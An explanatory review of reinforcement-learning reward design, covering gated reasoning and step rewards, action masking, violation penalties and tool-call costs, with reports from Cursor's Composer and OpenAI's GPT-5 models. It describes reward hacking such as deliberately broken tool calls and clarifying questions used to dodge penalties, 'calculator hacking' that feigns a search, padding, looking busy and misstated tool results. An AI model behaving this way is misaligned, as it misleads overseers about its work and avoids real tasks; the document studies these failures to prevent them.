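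Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with eight attempts per problem. Its average score on the code benchmarks was 50.4% before training, 54.9% after GRPO without the reasoning score and 57.4% after GRPO with the gated reasoning score. In a revised version of the paper, the last figure is 58.5%. Without the gate, the reasoning score rose almost to its maximum within 50 training steps while performance stagnated.

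A softer gate multiplied T by the share of tests passed, so that partly correct code could earn some of the score. With this gate, the model also performed consistently worse over the first 500 steps on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

The gate's effect on LiveCodeBench depended on problem difficulty. Compared with ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 68.3% on easy problems and from 15.1% to 20.8% on medium ones, but stayed at 9.7% on hard ones. A possible explanation is that the model rarely solved hard problems in training and so rarely received the reasoning score on them.

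The gated score adds the most reward on problems the model already solves reliably. When all eight attempts at a problem pass, only their reasoning scores differ, so standard GRPO turns even small differences between those scores into full-sized advantages. If the reward model overrates long explanations, the model will learn to pad its correct answers.

Across the three difficulty levels, responses were about 23% shorter than with ordinary GRPO. The design probably helped keep them short, because the reasoning gets a single score with a maximum of 1, so reward can't accumulate over extra steps. The reward model's training data also included reasoning that another model had deliberately made worse, for instance by adding irrelevant steps.

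### Step rewards only when every attempt fails

A bonus paid only on success can leave much of a training set without guidance, because every attempt at a problem may fail. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured the share of problems on which this happened. On MATH, it was 45.6% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 41.7% for one with 7 billion. On DAPO-MATH, a harder set, the shares were 82.9% and 79.2%. One pass of GRPO training lowered these four shares by only 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points.

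VeriGate uses the opposite gate. If a group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones, the model trains only on correctness, as in ordinary GRPO. If all eight are wrong, it trains on the scores of a process reward model (PRM). If all eight are right, it learns nothing from the group.

Within an all-wrong group, each step's credit is the sum of the PRM scores from that step to the end of the answer. The step's advantage is its credit minus the average credit of all steps in the group, divided by the standard deviation. The table gives the 1.5B model's mean accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

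| Reward during training | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correctness only, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Correctness only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| One PRM score per answer, no gate | 10.0 |
| One PRM score per answer, with the gate | 26.7 |
| Step credit, no gate | 21.7 |
| Step credit with the gate (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

The gate mattered more than the way of assigning credit. Both uses of the PRM did better than plain GRPO with the gate and worse without it. Adding the correctness reward to every PRM step score, without a gate, gave no consistent improvement.

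The evidence that VeriGate improves on training without a PRM is weaker. Agrawal and colleagues report a gain of about 20% over GRPO, but this is the average of the relative gains on six benchmarks, including one of 84% on AMC. Mean accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and AMC accounts for about two-thirds of that. For the 7B model, the reported gain is 12%, and mean accuracy rose from 42.0% to 43.6%. Dr. GRPO, which corrects a bias in GRPO and uses no PRM, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate on the smaller model.

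The benefit was much larger when the training set contained only hard problems. Agrawal and colleagues selected 2,969 MATH problems on which every attempt still failed after one pass of GRPO, and trained the 1.5B model only on those. The correctness reward was almost always zero on these problems, and training with it gave a mean benchmark accuracy of 14.9%. Using one PRM score per answer gave 23.4%, even though the model could exploit that reward, and VeriGate gave 24.7%.

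The single score did lead to exploitation. The resulting answers averaged 0.51 on the PRM used in training but only 0.03 on a different PRM. VeriGate's answers averaged 0.20 on the first PRM and 0.14 on the second, so its gains carried over better to a PRM it hadn't trained against. Both models' answers were correct less than 2% of the time in this comparison, so a better score from the second PRM didn't mean more correct answers.

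VeriGate also relies on the PRM where the PRM is least reliable. The PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions got low scores. Liu and colleagues also report that reward models can become less accurate when problem difficulty changes.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that a habit that raises or rescales every step's credit equally within a group leaves the advantages unchanged. But padding changes the credits unequally. Suppose every step scores 0.5, and one wrong answer has 4 steps while another has 10. The credits fall from 2 to 0.5 in the short answer and from 5 to 0.5 in the long one, and the average over all 14 steps is about 2.3. Every step of the short answer gets a negative advantage and the first six steps of the long one get a positive advantage, so training would favour openings that lead to long answers.

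The experiments don't test for this effect, and a limit of 512 tokens per answer left the 1.5B model little room for padding. Applying Clip to the PRM scores would remove the incentive to pad, but when every answer in a group is wrong, there is no success reward to offset Clip's own pressure towards very short answers.

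## Experiments on penalties for wrong actions

A designer can discourage a wrong action by penalizing it or remove it from the agent's choices. Removing it, which researchers call action masking, can't make inaction attractive, because the agent loses no reward for trying things.

A policy network usually gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A mask replaces the score of each invalid action with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before this conversion. If four actions have equal scores, each has a probability of 0.25. Masking one raises the probability of each of the others to one third, and training no longer changes the masked action's score in that state. Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the usual training calculation remains valid with a mask, then compared masks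 with penalties of several sizes.

### Masks and penalties on larger maps

The agent played a simplified strategy game in which a worker harvests resources and carries them to a base. Each harvest and each delivery earned a reward of 1, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. At every step the agent selected a unit by choosing its position on the map, but usually only two positions held a unit it could command. A random choice was therefore valid 12.5% of the time on a 4-by-4 map and about 0.35% of the time on a 24-by-24 map.

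The table gives the return at the end of training, averaged over four runs. The last four columns show the reward for an invalid action.

| Map | Mask | 0 | −0.01 | −0.1 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The penalties taught the agents to avoid invalid actions. On the 16-by-16 map, agents without a penalty chose an invalid unit about 187 times per episode, while agents with any of the three penalties almost never did. But the penalized agents also harvested almost nothing. They had found their first reward within the first 4% of training on every map, so finding it wasn't their only difficulty.

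A penalty of 1 was the worst choice on most maps, and Huang and Ontañón think it discouraged exploration. On the largest map, an agent choosing units at random would lose about 199 per episode, while a good agent earns 40. A smaller penalty worked perfectly on the smallest map, but no penalty worked on the other maps.

### How a useful action disappears before the agent needs it

Some actions are invalid almost everywhere but essential in a few places. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to walk along a corridor and descend a staircase. The agent tries "descend" in the corridor, where it is invalid, and training makes that action less likely. Because one network handles every state, "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase before the agent gets there.

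They prove that this probability can fall exponentially with the number of updates. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 1 in 43 to below 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames. Their experiments compared training with and without a mask and didn't test different penalty sizes. But in their formula, the probability falls faster the worse an action looks compared with the alternatives, so a penalty should speed up the decline.

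Unmasked agents eventually recovered. With the strongest network, they reached a return of 43.9 in Craftax, compared with 45.6 for masked agents. When the researchers removed the mask, the masked agents' return fell to −0.9 because they had never needed to learn which actions were valid. In Huang and Ontañón's game, agents that lost their mask still scored between 17 and 34. To avoid depending on a supplied mask, Zabounidis and colleagues train the network to predict which actions are valid and use those predictions as the mask. This agent scored 43.2.

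*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) argues that penalties make it slow to learn whether a rule permits an action, because they mix this fixed fact with rewards that vary by chance.

*VAM* (2026) adapts masking to language models that play chess. The state includes the allowed moves, and any other move incurs a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. A finite penalty only discourages disallowed moves, whereas an infinite one would amount to a true mask. Because a disallowed move ends the attempt, the model could learn to use one to quit early, so the penalty has to exceed the expected loss from playing on.

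### Penalizing repetition

A designer who can't list the wrong actions may still be able to penalise repetition. In *Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning*, Wagner, Arndt and colleagues (2023) deduct 1 whenever a move leads the agent to repeat a combination of state and action from earlier in the episode. In the corridor, an agent going back and forth between cells 1 and 2 would soon lose 2 per round trip, more than the 0.8 it gains. Standing still also brings the penalty, because it repeats a state and an action.

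The agent also checks for repetition in five cropped views of its surroundings, the smallest covering only two squares. In a small view, walking into a wall looks the same everywhere, so the agent can learn to avoid all walls after trying a few. The method needed less experience than competing methods on various grid tasks where the main reward is hard to find.

Some tasks require the agent to go back. Walking out of a dead end incurs no penalty the first time, because the agent leaves each cell in a new direction. Repeated deliveries are harder to accommodate. Huang and Ontañón's worker has to return to its base after every harvest, and their agent's observations count resources only up to "four or more". Once the mine and the base both hold more than four, a complete delivery trip ends in the same observation it started from, so a penalty for repetition would punish useful work. To prevent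 this, the state must record what the trip achieved.

### Rewarding success and penalizing violations separately

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) consider agents that make phone calls and handle support tickets. Such an agent may resolve more cases by breaking rules, for example by calling someone who has asked not to be contacted, and a reward for success alone would reinforce this. Their method adds a program that checks each action against fixed rules. It penalizes actions that break a rule and gives credit for those that meet an obligation, such as reading a file before overwriting it. The penalty or credit applies to the words that make up the action, while the reward for success applies to the whole attempt.

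The method normalises the success rewards separately from the penalties and credits before combining them. Suppose only the first of four attempts succeeds, and the first and second each break a rule at a penalty of 0.1. If the designer subtracts the penalties before normalising, the rewards are 0.9, −0.1, 0 and 0. The first attempt then gets an advantage of +1.49 and the second −0.64, so on balance training reinforces the violation.

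With separate normalisation, the first attempt gets +1.5 for success and the second gets −0.5, while each violation gets −0.87. If the two parts are added with equal weight, the violation in the first attempt receives +0.63 and the one in the second receives −1.37, so on balance training discourages violations.

When every attempt fails, a reward for success gives the model nothing to learn from, but penalties usually still do, because the attempts tend to differ in which rules they broke. Credits for progress are less dependable because they only help if some attempts make progress. In Li and Shi's software-repair experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model, none of 156 attempts fixed even one failing test, so a credit for each fixed test would have taught the model nothing. Penalties can still favour inaction, however, because the failed attempt that broke the fewest rules may be the one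 that did the least.

On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on success broke a rule in nearly every episode. With the full method, violations fell almost to zero and success stayed high. Li and Shi then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where agents run real commands and can do real damage, such as deleting a database:

| Average over five runs | Success reward only | RLVP |
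|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in completed tasks is well within the variation between runs, and the agent didn't avoid violations by doing nothing. But it completed so few tasks that the experiment can't show whether the penalty would make a more capable agent complete fewer.

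### Four rules for penalties

Li and Shi recommend penalizing specific actions rather than a lack of progress. They also recommend keeping the success reward dominant, pairing each penalty with a credit for the right action, and making sure that the agent can find the right action and can't fake it. Their experiments support some of these rules better than others.

Penalizing a specific action can discourage an agent from acting if the task requires that action, just as penalizing a lack of progress can lead an agent to avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. In a simulation of airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before acting made the agent stop taking risky actions altogether, and its performance collapsed. Rules based on the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, prevented the collapse, but agents with these rules did no better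 on average than agents trained only on success.

The clearest evidence for keeping the success reward comes from theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model with only a penalty for failed steps, and its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. When they added a reward for progress, two of the three runs still collapsed. No run collapsed under the three reward schemes that had no penalty.

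The benefit of the paired credit is less clear because the main comparison removed the credit together with a set of scripted demonstrations. In a smaller test on file-handling tasks, removing the credit alone left more groups without a learning signal and lowered final success.

The need for a reachable action has stronger support. In one task, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. Agents trained on rewards alone never read the access file, so they never earned the credit for reading it and never solved the task. One scripted demonstration raised success on new examples to 100%.

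Li and Shi tested whether violations need a mechanical check by replacing the rule-checking program with the model's own judgement. The model caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false. Agents trained on its judgements completed no tasks, while agents trained with the program completed 33% on average. Li and Shi call the program decisive in every run, but a mean of 33% with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points is what one run at 100% and two at 0% would give.

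### Collecting the credit for its own sake

An agent can collect a paired credit repeatedly if it can create the obligation that the credit rewards it for meeting. Similarly, the code-repair agent could make a pointless edit to renew its testing bonus.

The appendix to *RLVP* contains a result that looks partly like this. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs, with credits for running tests and making edits. By the end of training, it ran the tests 7.6 times per episode in one run and 12.9 times in the other, several times as often as a model trained only on success. Neither model fixed any bugs. Li and Shi acknowledge that the credits directly reward some of this activity, but point out that untested edits and repeated errors also became rarer, which is better evidence that the model had become more careful.

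In the file-handling tasks, leaving the credits in place for too long made episodes needlessly long, and phasing them out once the agent followed the rules protected its final success rate. Phasing out made no clear difference in theorem proving, where the credit rewarded each fall in the number of goals left to prove. A model could also exploit that credit by introducing trivial goals and then proving them, but the models trained with it ended up proving nearly all the theorems. In the three-run comparison, the most consistent results came from giving the progress credit only if the proof eventually succeeded.

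Bonuses for using tools can cause the same problem. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewarding every tool call regardless of its usefulness led to very high call rates and many redundant calls. Requiring a correct answer for the bonus doesn't fully solve this. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for responses that called a tool and answered correctly, and the model began to call the tool much more often even on questions it could answer without it.

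### Penalizing failed code

Code that fails to run can still help a model reach a correct answer. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), 39.4% of a model's correct responses to competition mathematics problems included such code. The model could use the error messages to revise its work. By contrast, 36% of its wrong responses resulted from code that ran but contained faulty logic.

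A penalty for failed code may discourage useful attempts. *ToRL* (2025) found that such a penalty brought no improvement, and suggested that the model may have written overly simple code to avoid errors. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) found that the size of the incentive mattered. One model's peak accuracy was 43.1% with a weight of 0.1 on whether code ran and 37.9% without that incentive, but a weight of 0.5 reduced performance. More specific penalties may also help. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), training was smoother with separate penalties for malformed calls, failed runs and repeated errors than with a single coarse penalty.

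### Charging for tool calls

Designers also penalise actions that are not wrong but use a lot of resources. Rewarding a language model only for correct answers does not discourage unnecessary searches or calculations. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), such training raised one model's tool use from 2.2 to 6.8 turns per problem.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, introduced OTC-PO, which multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks with each call. A wrong answer earns nothing however few calls it uses, so the model can't gain by giving up cheaply. In their version for PPO, the factor for m calls is

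cos(mπ/(2m + c)),

where a larger c makes calls cheaper. OTC-PO reduced tool calls by up to 68.3% with comparable accuracy.

Even with the multiplication, guessing can still earn a higher average reward than making a call. With c = 1, a correct answer earns 1 without a call and 0.5 with one call. A model that guesses correctly 60% of the time averages 0.6, while a model that makes one call and is always right averages 0.5. With c = 4, the factor for one call is 0.87, so guessing earns a higher average reward only if it is right more than 87% of the time.

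Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, propose charging less on hard problems. They give each problem a difficulty d, the share of attempts that failed, and multiply the reward by

d + (1 − d)e^(−x),

where x is the number of calls beyond the fewest that any correct attempt needed. If 15 of 16 attempts fail, two extra calls reduce a correct answer's reward by about 5%. If only two fail, the same calls reduce it by about 76%. At least two attempts in each group must do without tools, which tests whether the model needs them.

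Compared with GRPO, Chen and colleagues' method cut calls by 18% to 25% and improved average performance by 7% to 10% in relative terms. Part of that improvement came from a separate change that gives some words more weight in training. The cost also helped, because without it the model made 3.49 calls per question instead of 1.99 on one set of search questions, and its accuracy score fell from 54.1 to 51.2. They also object to fixed caps on calls, because a cap can cut off an attempt that needs more steps.

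### When tool use falls to zero

In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters using OTC-PO. Only the largest almost entirely stopped using tools after step 300, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt.

Ye and colleagues describe two routes to such a collapse. A reward for efficiency can let a model gain by skipping calls it needs to gather evidence. And once every attempt in a group uses the same number of calls, the cost no longer distinguishes between them, so it can't reverse the collapse. They separately criticise OTC-PO's standard for efficiency. Its GRPO version compares each attempt with the correct attempt that used the fewest calls, so the standard changes as the model does. If one attempt guesses the answer correctly without a tool, the standard for that question drops to zero calls.

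CARE-PO sets a budget of tool calls for each task before training. It also lists the evidence needed and counts missing evidence against the budget. With its middle setting and a budget of four calls, a correct answer backed by all the evidence earns a reward of 1.23 if it took two calls and 0.62 if it took eight. Without any calls, a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Each group of attempts also includes a successful one recorded before training, which can help the model return to using tools if its own attempts keep failing.

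None of the three models trained with CARE-PO stopped using tools. On GAIA, a set of research tasks, the largest model's calls fell from 10.66 to 5.20 per question at the economical setting, while its success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%. On four sets of simpler search questions, the 9-billion-parameter model made fewer calls but also gave fewer correct answers. Ye and colleagues tested CARE-PO without the charge for missing evidence only on that model, which hadn't collapsed under OTC-PO either, so it is unclear which part of CARE-PO prevents the collapse.

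Models can also stop using tools when the reward doesn't penalize calls. In an early run described in *ParaVT* (2026), a video model went from 2.5 tool calls per attempt to none by the seventh training step. Penalizing the model for skipping tools kept it calling them, but its output was still poorly formatted. But an image model described in *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) remained accurate after it stopped using its zoom tool during training. An identical model that never had the tool finished 1.1 points lower, so the early practice with it may have helped.

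### Limits instead of prices

Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on violations or costs instead of a fixed penalty for each one. The agent must maximise its reward while averaging, for example, no more than 0.1 violations per episode. Zabounidis and colleagues cite constrained policy optimisation, a 2017 method that keeps each update small while trying to respect the limit. Another common approach automatically raises a penalty while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it when the agent is below.

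A fixed penalty keeps rewarding the agent for reducing violations, even if it has to give up some successes, whereas a limit on violations removes one incentive for inaction because the agent has no reason to go below the permitted level. Early in training, an agent that never succeeds can still satisfy the limit most easily by doing nothing. If the limit is zero and every way of completing the task involves a violation, doing nothing remains the best permitted policy however long the agent trains.

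Wang, Qian and colleagues aim to minimise tool calls while still requiring a correct answer, but their reward trades accuracy against tool calls and can favour a less accurate model. Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, come closer to that goal by training accuracy and efficiency as separate objectives, so that the model learns to solve tasks before it learns to use fewer tools. The resulting model, Metis, made far fewer tool calls and became more accurate.

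## Reports from the training of commercial models

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on its users' live sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it again, as often as every five hours. They disclose two exploits in which the model avoided negative rewards by not producing the work that would have earned them.

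### Broken tool calls

Cursor's Composer model reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls. Cursor at first discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer began to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

An example with a broken call is discarded and earns neither a reward nor a penalty, so breaking a call avoids the penalty for failure just as doing nothing would. If a success earns 1 and a failure −1, breaking the call has a higher expected reward than attempting the task whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

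Discarding an example doesn't directly reinforce the broken call, so the effect was probably indirect. Training makes valid calls less likely when they lead to failure. Because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, other outputs then become more likely, including broken calls, which aren't penalized because their examples are discarded. This mechanism doesn't require a plan, although Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate.

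Cursor's fix was to count broken calls as negative examples. For this to work fully, the penalty for a broken call must be at least as large as the penalty for an ordinary failure. If it were only 0.5 in the example above, a broken call would still be the better choice on tasks with less than a 25% chance of success. Jackson and colleagues don't report how Cursor noticed the problem, how large the penalty is or how often broken calls occurred before and after the change.

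*Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents on a mixture of tasks, describes a similar weakness. A language model graded the agent's work too leniently when tool calls were invalid, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward on one set of tasks. The researchers strengthened the checks on whether calls ran, shortened the attempts, and ended an attempt with a reward of zero as soon as the agent made a malformed call. Training then stayed stable from step 170 to step 270. They made these changes together, so the effect of each one is unknown. A reward of zero works as a penalty only if other attempts usually earn more. If failures earn negative rewards, as they did for Composer, a reward of zero would still give the agent an incentive to make broken calls.

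### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes. A clarifying question contains no edit, so it could not be penalised for bad code, and Composer learned to ask questions when an edit was risky. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was editing code much less often, and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. The post doesn't give the new rule.

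This exploit is harder to fix because Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk in the reward function that kept the incentive to ask from reversing, but they don't explain the quirk.

One possible fix is a small penalty for each question. If a good edit earns 1 and a bad one −1, asking without a penalty is the better choice when a good edit is less than 50% likely, and a penalty of 0.2 lowers that threshold to 40%. Too large a penalty would cause the opposite problem, edits that the user didn't want. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate test for each error. One uses ambiguous requests, and the other uses questions that the model should answer without editing any code.

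Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to get away with in training on live sessions, because real users are less forgiving than a simulated test. They compare each attempted hack to a bug report. Their own examples fit the argument poorly. When Cursor discarded an invalid call, it also discarded whatever the model could have learned from the user's reaction. When the model asked a question instead of editing, the user had no code to reject, and Cursor found this second exploit by tracking how often the model edited.

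They also report that, in a comparison on live users, training on user sessions raised a measure of how often edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The comparison covered the whole training process, so it doesn't test either fix. If the first measure is the share of edits that stay, a model could also raise it by avoiding risky edits.

### Charging less for each extra step

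Composer 2's reward includes a charge for effort. The effort x is a weighted sum of the tokens in the model's thinking, tool calls, tool outputs and final message, together with the number of tool calls and turns. The charge is

((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where k and q set the shape of the curve. Each further unit of effort costs about (1 + kx)^(−q), so the price per unit starts at 1 and falls as the work goes on. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, a unit costs 0.5 after 3 units and 0.1 after 99. Cursor reasons that extra effort matters more on a task that takes a few tool calls than on one that takes hundreds.

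The curve also weakens the incentive to give up early. With these settings, a failed attempt of 99 units receives a penalty of 18, compared with 99 under a constant penalty of 1 per unit. If q is above 1, the total penalty can never exceed 1/(k(q − 1)), which limits how much the model can avoid by giving up. Cursor doesn't publish its values for k, q or the weights, so outsiders can't calculate when giving up would earn more reward than trying.

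Cursor also skips GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which would magnify small reward differences between equally correct attempts. If four correct attempts receive effort penalties of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, the one with the smallest penalty gets an advantage of 0.01 without the division and 1.22 with it.

The reward also includes terms for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. A model can avoid the to-do list penalty by never making a list.

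Cursor watches for unexpected habits during training and occasionally adds a reward to correct them. In two examples it gives, the model started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and to use only the terminal instead of its other tools. The report doesn't explain either habit, but the effort penalty is a possible cause. If tokens in an edit have a lower weight than thinking tokens, reasoning is penalized less when it's in a comment. A single terminal command can also replace several tool calls.

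### A browser used as a calculator

OpenAI found a different exploit in GPT-5.1, which was available to ChatGPT users from November 2025. The model used its browser tool to do calculations while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this calculator hacking and classify it as a new form of reward hacking. Calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in a comparison of GPT-5 models in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

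Sheahan and Carroll write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) that the model learned to use search superficially. A bonus for using the web tool could produce this behaviour if nothing checked what the model used it for. This is an inference, because none of these three accounts gives the reward rule. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, tracks what is apparently the same behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests another possible incentive, which is to avoid citing web pages, since a calculation returns none.

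To measure how often such behaviour occurs, Williams and colleagues removed identifying details from ChatGPT conversations and had another model grade the final response in each. For behaviours such as calculator hacking, the grader also read ChatGPT's reasoning. The researchers forecast GPT-5.4's rates by having it rewrite the final responses in earlier conversations. The table gives rates per 100,000 responses.

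| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation or clarification | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

Calculator hacking more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although OpenAI already knew about it. It remained rare, at about one response in 2,800. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between their simulation and the live product.

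They also found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, but they already knew about the behaviour when they ran this test. Sheahan and Carroll found a similar rate for GPT-5.1 when it responded to public conversations from 2023 and 2024, so the behaviour doesn't depend on one company's private data.

The needless requests in the table resemble Composer's clarifying questions, and OpenAI had also seen such requests in GPT-5.1. But OpenAI doesn't link them to a reward rule, and they may have a different cause from Composer's questions.

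### What the companies leave out

The Cursor and OpenAI reports are good evidence that these exploits occur in commercial training as well as in small test environments, but much weaker evidence of how common the exploits are, because each company chooses what to disclose. Both of Cursor's detailed examples end with a successful repair, in a post that promotes the training method. OpenAI's figures are less flattering, since they include an exploit that became more common and a forecast that failed to predict this.

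Neither company publishes enough of its reward function for outsiders to check the arithmetic. Sheahan and Carroll point out that outside evaluators generally can't see the user conversations either.

There is even less evidence that the fixes worked. Cursor doesn't report training the same model with and without either change. A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret, because the model is updated every few hours on new user data and could improve for other reasons.

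### Looking busy

Smaller projects sometimes disclose the reward rule. OpenPipe, a company that makes training software, gave an email agent partial credit for taking more turns, to encourage it to explore. According to ZenML's summary of the project, the agent repeated its last tool call until it reached the turn limit. This is a second-hand account of one early experiment, without figures, but the behaviour closely matches what the rule rewarded.

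OpenPipe tried other intermediate rewards, but they didn't speed up training, probably because the agent already gave enough correct answers to learn from. In a summary of OpenPipe's talk, the conference organiser AI Engineer shows the agent's score rising from about 0.40 to 0.96. If 0.40 was the share of correct answers, about 98% of groups of eight attempts would have contained both a success and a failure at the start of training, leaving little need for a progress bonus.

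*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training runs on one or a few graphics processors, a far smaller scale than Cursor's. Verma warns that an agent rewarded for each form field it fills in may keep filling in fields without ever submitting the form. If each entry earns 0.1 and submission earns 1, 50 entries earn five times as much as submission. The chapter gives this example as advice and doesn't report a run in which it happened, but Verma compares it to "looking busy", a failure from the book's own experiments with software repair.

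Verma's main advice is to pay for steps only when the agent achieves the real goal. Because a strict gate gives no guidance to an agent that never succeeds, the book divides rewards into three groups:

| Reward | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Valid tool calls, safety, penalties for loops | Always |
| Progress, such as correct values in a form | When a program confirms the result |
| Efficiency and quality of the route | After success or confirmed progress |

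An agent could still exploit this scheme. Because every valid tool call is rewarded, the agent could collect more reward by repeating valid calls, so penalizing invalid calls instead would be safer. The efficiency rewards also become available once progress is confirmed, so an agent could fill in the form correctly, collect those rewards and never submit the form. To prevent this, the reward for submission must be larger than anything the agent gains by stopping or delaying.

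The book has measurements for a search agent. Its reward added together terms for a correct answer, use of evidence, low cost and little repetition. The reward held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma replaced the sum with

F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × E,

where F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1, and E is the sum of the other terms. The sigmoid function rises smoothly with F1. A completely wrong answer earns nothing from E, a half-right answer earns 31% of it, and a perfect answer earns 73%. The formula also removes the penalties in E from completely wrong answers, so a failed attempt costs the same after twenty searches as after two.

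Verma reports that this gate worked and that a plain sum, fixed weights and normalising each term separately all did worse. Cursor and OpenAI provide less of a comparison, but Verma's measurements are noisy. Two evaluations of the agent's best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. This gap is unexplained, and it is larger than the fall in accuracy that Verma attributes to reward hacking. By the book's calculation, confirming a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 16 training runs of each version, and confirming a difference of 2 points takes about 99.

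## Studies of how rewards are designed and checked

Company reports rarely explain how designers chose a reward's terms and amounts. Academic papers often leave this out too, so Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, asked the researchers. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten in detail. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error. They chose some terms, trained an agent and adjusted the reward until the agent drove well enough.

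### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers |
| Does it rank two drives in the opposite order from people? | Yes for 7 of 9 rewards |
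| Does it accept more risk than people would? | Yes for all 9 |
| Does it pay for a bad habit that the trained agent shows? | One example, a racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | Not counted |
| Do two terms measure the same outcome? | Not counted |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes for all 8 teams that answered |
| Is the published description incomplete? | Yes in 9 of 10 papers |

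The second check compared crashing halfway through a trip with staying parked. Seven rewards gave the crash a higher return. The one published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 for each metre of progress and deducts only 0.00002 for a collision that wrecks the car. Knox and colleagues estimate that crashing halfway through a one-kilometre trip returns 501, staying parked returns 0 and arriving returns 1,003. Arriving is still the best outcome under this reward, but an agent that can't arrive does better by driving until it crashes than by staying parked.

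### The crash rate at which driving and parking are equal

The third check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same return. One of the two rewards that passed the second check is for crossing a road junction. It deducts 0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and gives 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car waits for the full limit of 20 seconds:

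| Outcome | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Successful crossing | 20 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Staying parked | 100 | −1 |
| Crash halfway across | 10 | −10 − 0.1 = −10.1 |

If the car crosses safely with probability p, driving and parking are equal when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. This is the early-exit threshold from before, with parking as the exit. The car then makes about 5.06 safe crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long and the crash comes halfway through one, so the car travels 111 metres per crash. Any car that does better than that earns more by driving than by parking.

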